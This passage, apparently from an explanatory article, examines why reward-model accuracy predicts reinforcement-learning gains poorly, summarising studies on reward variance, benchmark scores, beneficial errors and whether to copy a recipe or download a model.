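| 40 | 80% | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Random words | Almost 0% | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both models rank every pair correctly and would make the same choice in best-of-N selection. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, the push toward an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. That average is 0.20 under A and 0.92 under B, so the push toward the answer 37.50 is 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 under A and 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016 under B. The push is smaller under B because most of B's reward range separates good answers from ones the policy never writes.

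Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by the variance of the rewards for a policy's own answers, which is 0.16 for A and 0.0016 for B. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 100 makes this bound about 4.6 times as long. Some training methods divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would remove the difference between A and B in this example.

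Razin and colleagues also trained five reward models from the same 2.8-billion-parameter language model, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy the reward models would later be used to train. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, in place of human judgment. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. The table shows three of the six after the researchers put their scores on a common scale.

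| | Trained on the policy's answers | Trained on other models' answers | Perfect ranking, squeezed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | 63.0% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.314 | 0.111 |

The second reward model would score 13 points higher than the first on a benchmark made from other models' answers, but it is seven points worse on the answers it would have to score in training. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with a measure that combined variance and accuracy.

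These correlations rest on six reward models, one of them built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. High variance isn't enough on its own. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but was too inaccurate to produce the best results. Accuracy also matters more in long runs, where a policy has more time to exploit the reward model's errors.

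### Tests on more policies

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used 13 reward models to train four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with three runs for each combination. The prompts were general instructions, and ArmoRM again supplied the true reward. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 items, with ArmoRM's preferences as the labels, correlated negatively with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on prompts used in training predicted the gain better, but the correlation was still below 0.4.

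The official leaderboard scores were no better at predicting gains for the policy Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Skywork's second-series model on Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1 and raised the policy's true reward by 0.238, while RM-Gemma-2B scores 30.6 and raised it by 0.329. Across the 11 reward models with official scores, the rank correlation between score and gain is about −0.4, which could be due to chance with so few models.

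Shang and colleagues point out that some scoring errors can speed up training even though they lower the reward model's accuracy. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is 0, so the push toward the best answer is 0.05 and the push toward the mediocre one is 0.40. Training concentrates on the mediocre answer and stalls there. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.90, the push toward the best answer rises to 0.095, and the mediocre answer becomes less likely.

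They therefore designed a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but still not well.

The same reward model can also help one policy and harm another. A small InternLM2 reward model raised the true reward of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 0.220 but lowered that of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% in both cases, and no single benchmark score could have predicted both results.

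These experiments also suggest that a reward model does not always need to share a lineage with the model it is used to improve. Skywork's second-series reward models built on Qwen3 raised the true reward of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 0.268 to 0.281, while the two built on Llama raised it by 0.238 and 0.286. A model built on Llama 3 supplied the true reward, so any bias should have favored the Llama reward models.

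Other studies also find that accuracy is a weak predictor of training results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported a weak positive correlation between the two and found that equally accurate reward models could produce different policies. For generative reward models, *R-Align* (2026) found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of their verdicts and the quality of the resulting policies. The correlation reached 0.95 on HelpSteer3 when the score was also based on a check of the written reasons.

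There is less evidence about reasoning tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning policy. Using a 72-billion-parameter reward model led to about 3% higher accuracy on the competition set AIME25 than using a 7-billion-parameter one. On code, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%.

### Copying the recipe or downloading the model

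Malik and colleagues advise developers who want a reward model for reinforcement learning to apply the highest-scoring model's training recipe in their own setup rather than download the model itself. In their matched comparison, a reward model trained with that recipe on the policy's own backbone produced a much better policy than the top-scoring model did, although it scored lower on RewardBench 2 (68.0 versus 72.6).

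But several other recipes worked just as well on that backbone, including ones that used only Tulu's data. The results therefore support matching the backbone and prompts more than they support copying the winning recipe. Copying a recipe with its original data can even be a mistake, since the reward models trained only on Skywork's data did worse.

Downloading a finished reward model is more reasonable for best-of-N selection. The three Llama reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's answers, even though their lineage differs from Tulu's.

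The advice about lineage rests on a narrow set of experiments. All 17 runs started from one policy, and every reward model used the same tokenizer because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. This ruled out reward models built on Qwen or Gemma, and only three came from a different lineage. Each reported result is also from the best checkpoint in a set of runs, which hides any later decline. Repeating the matched Tulu and Llama comparison with a Llama Instruct policy would show whether a shared lineage matters or whether Tulu's backbone makes better reward models for PPO.
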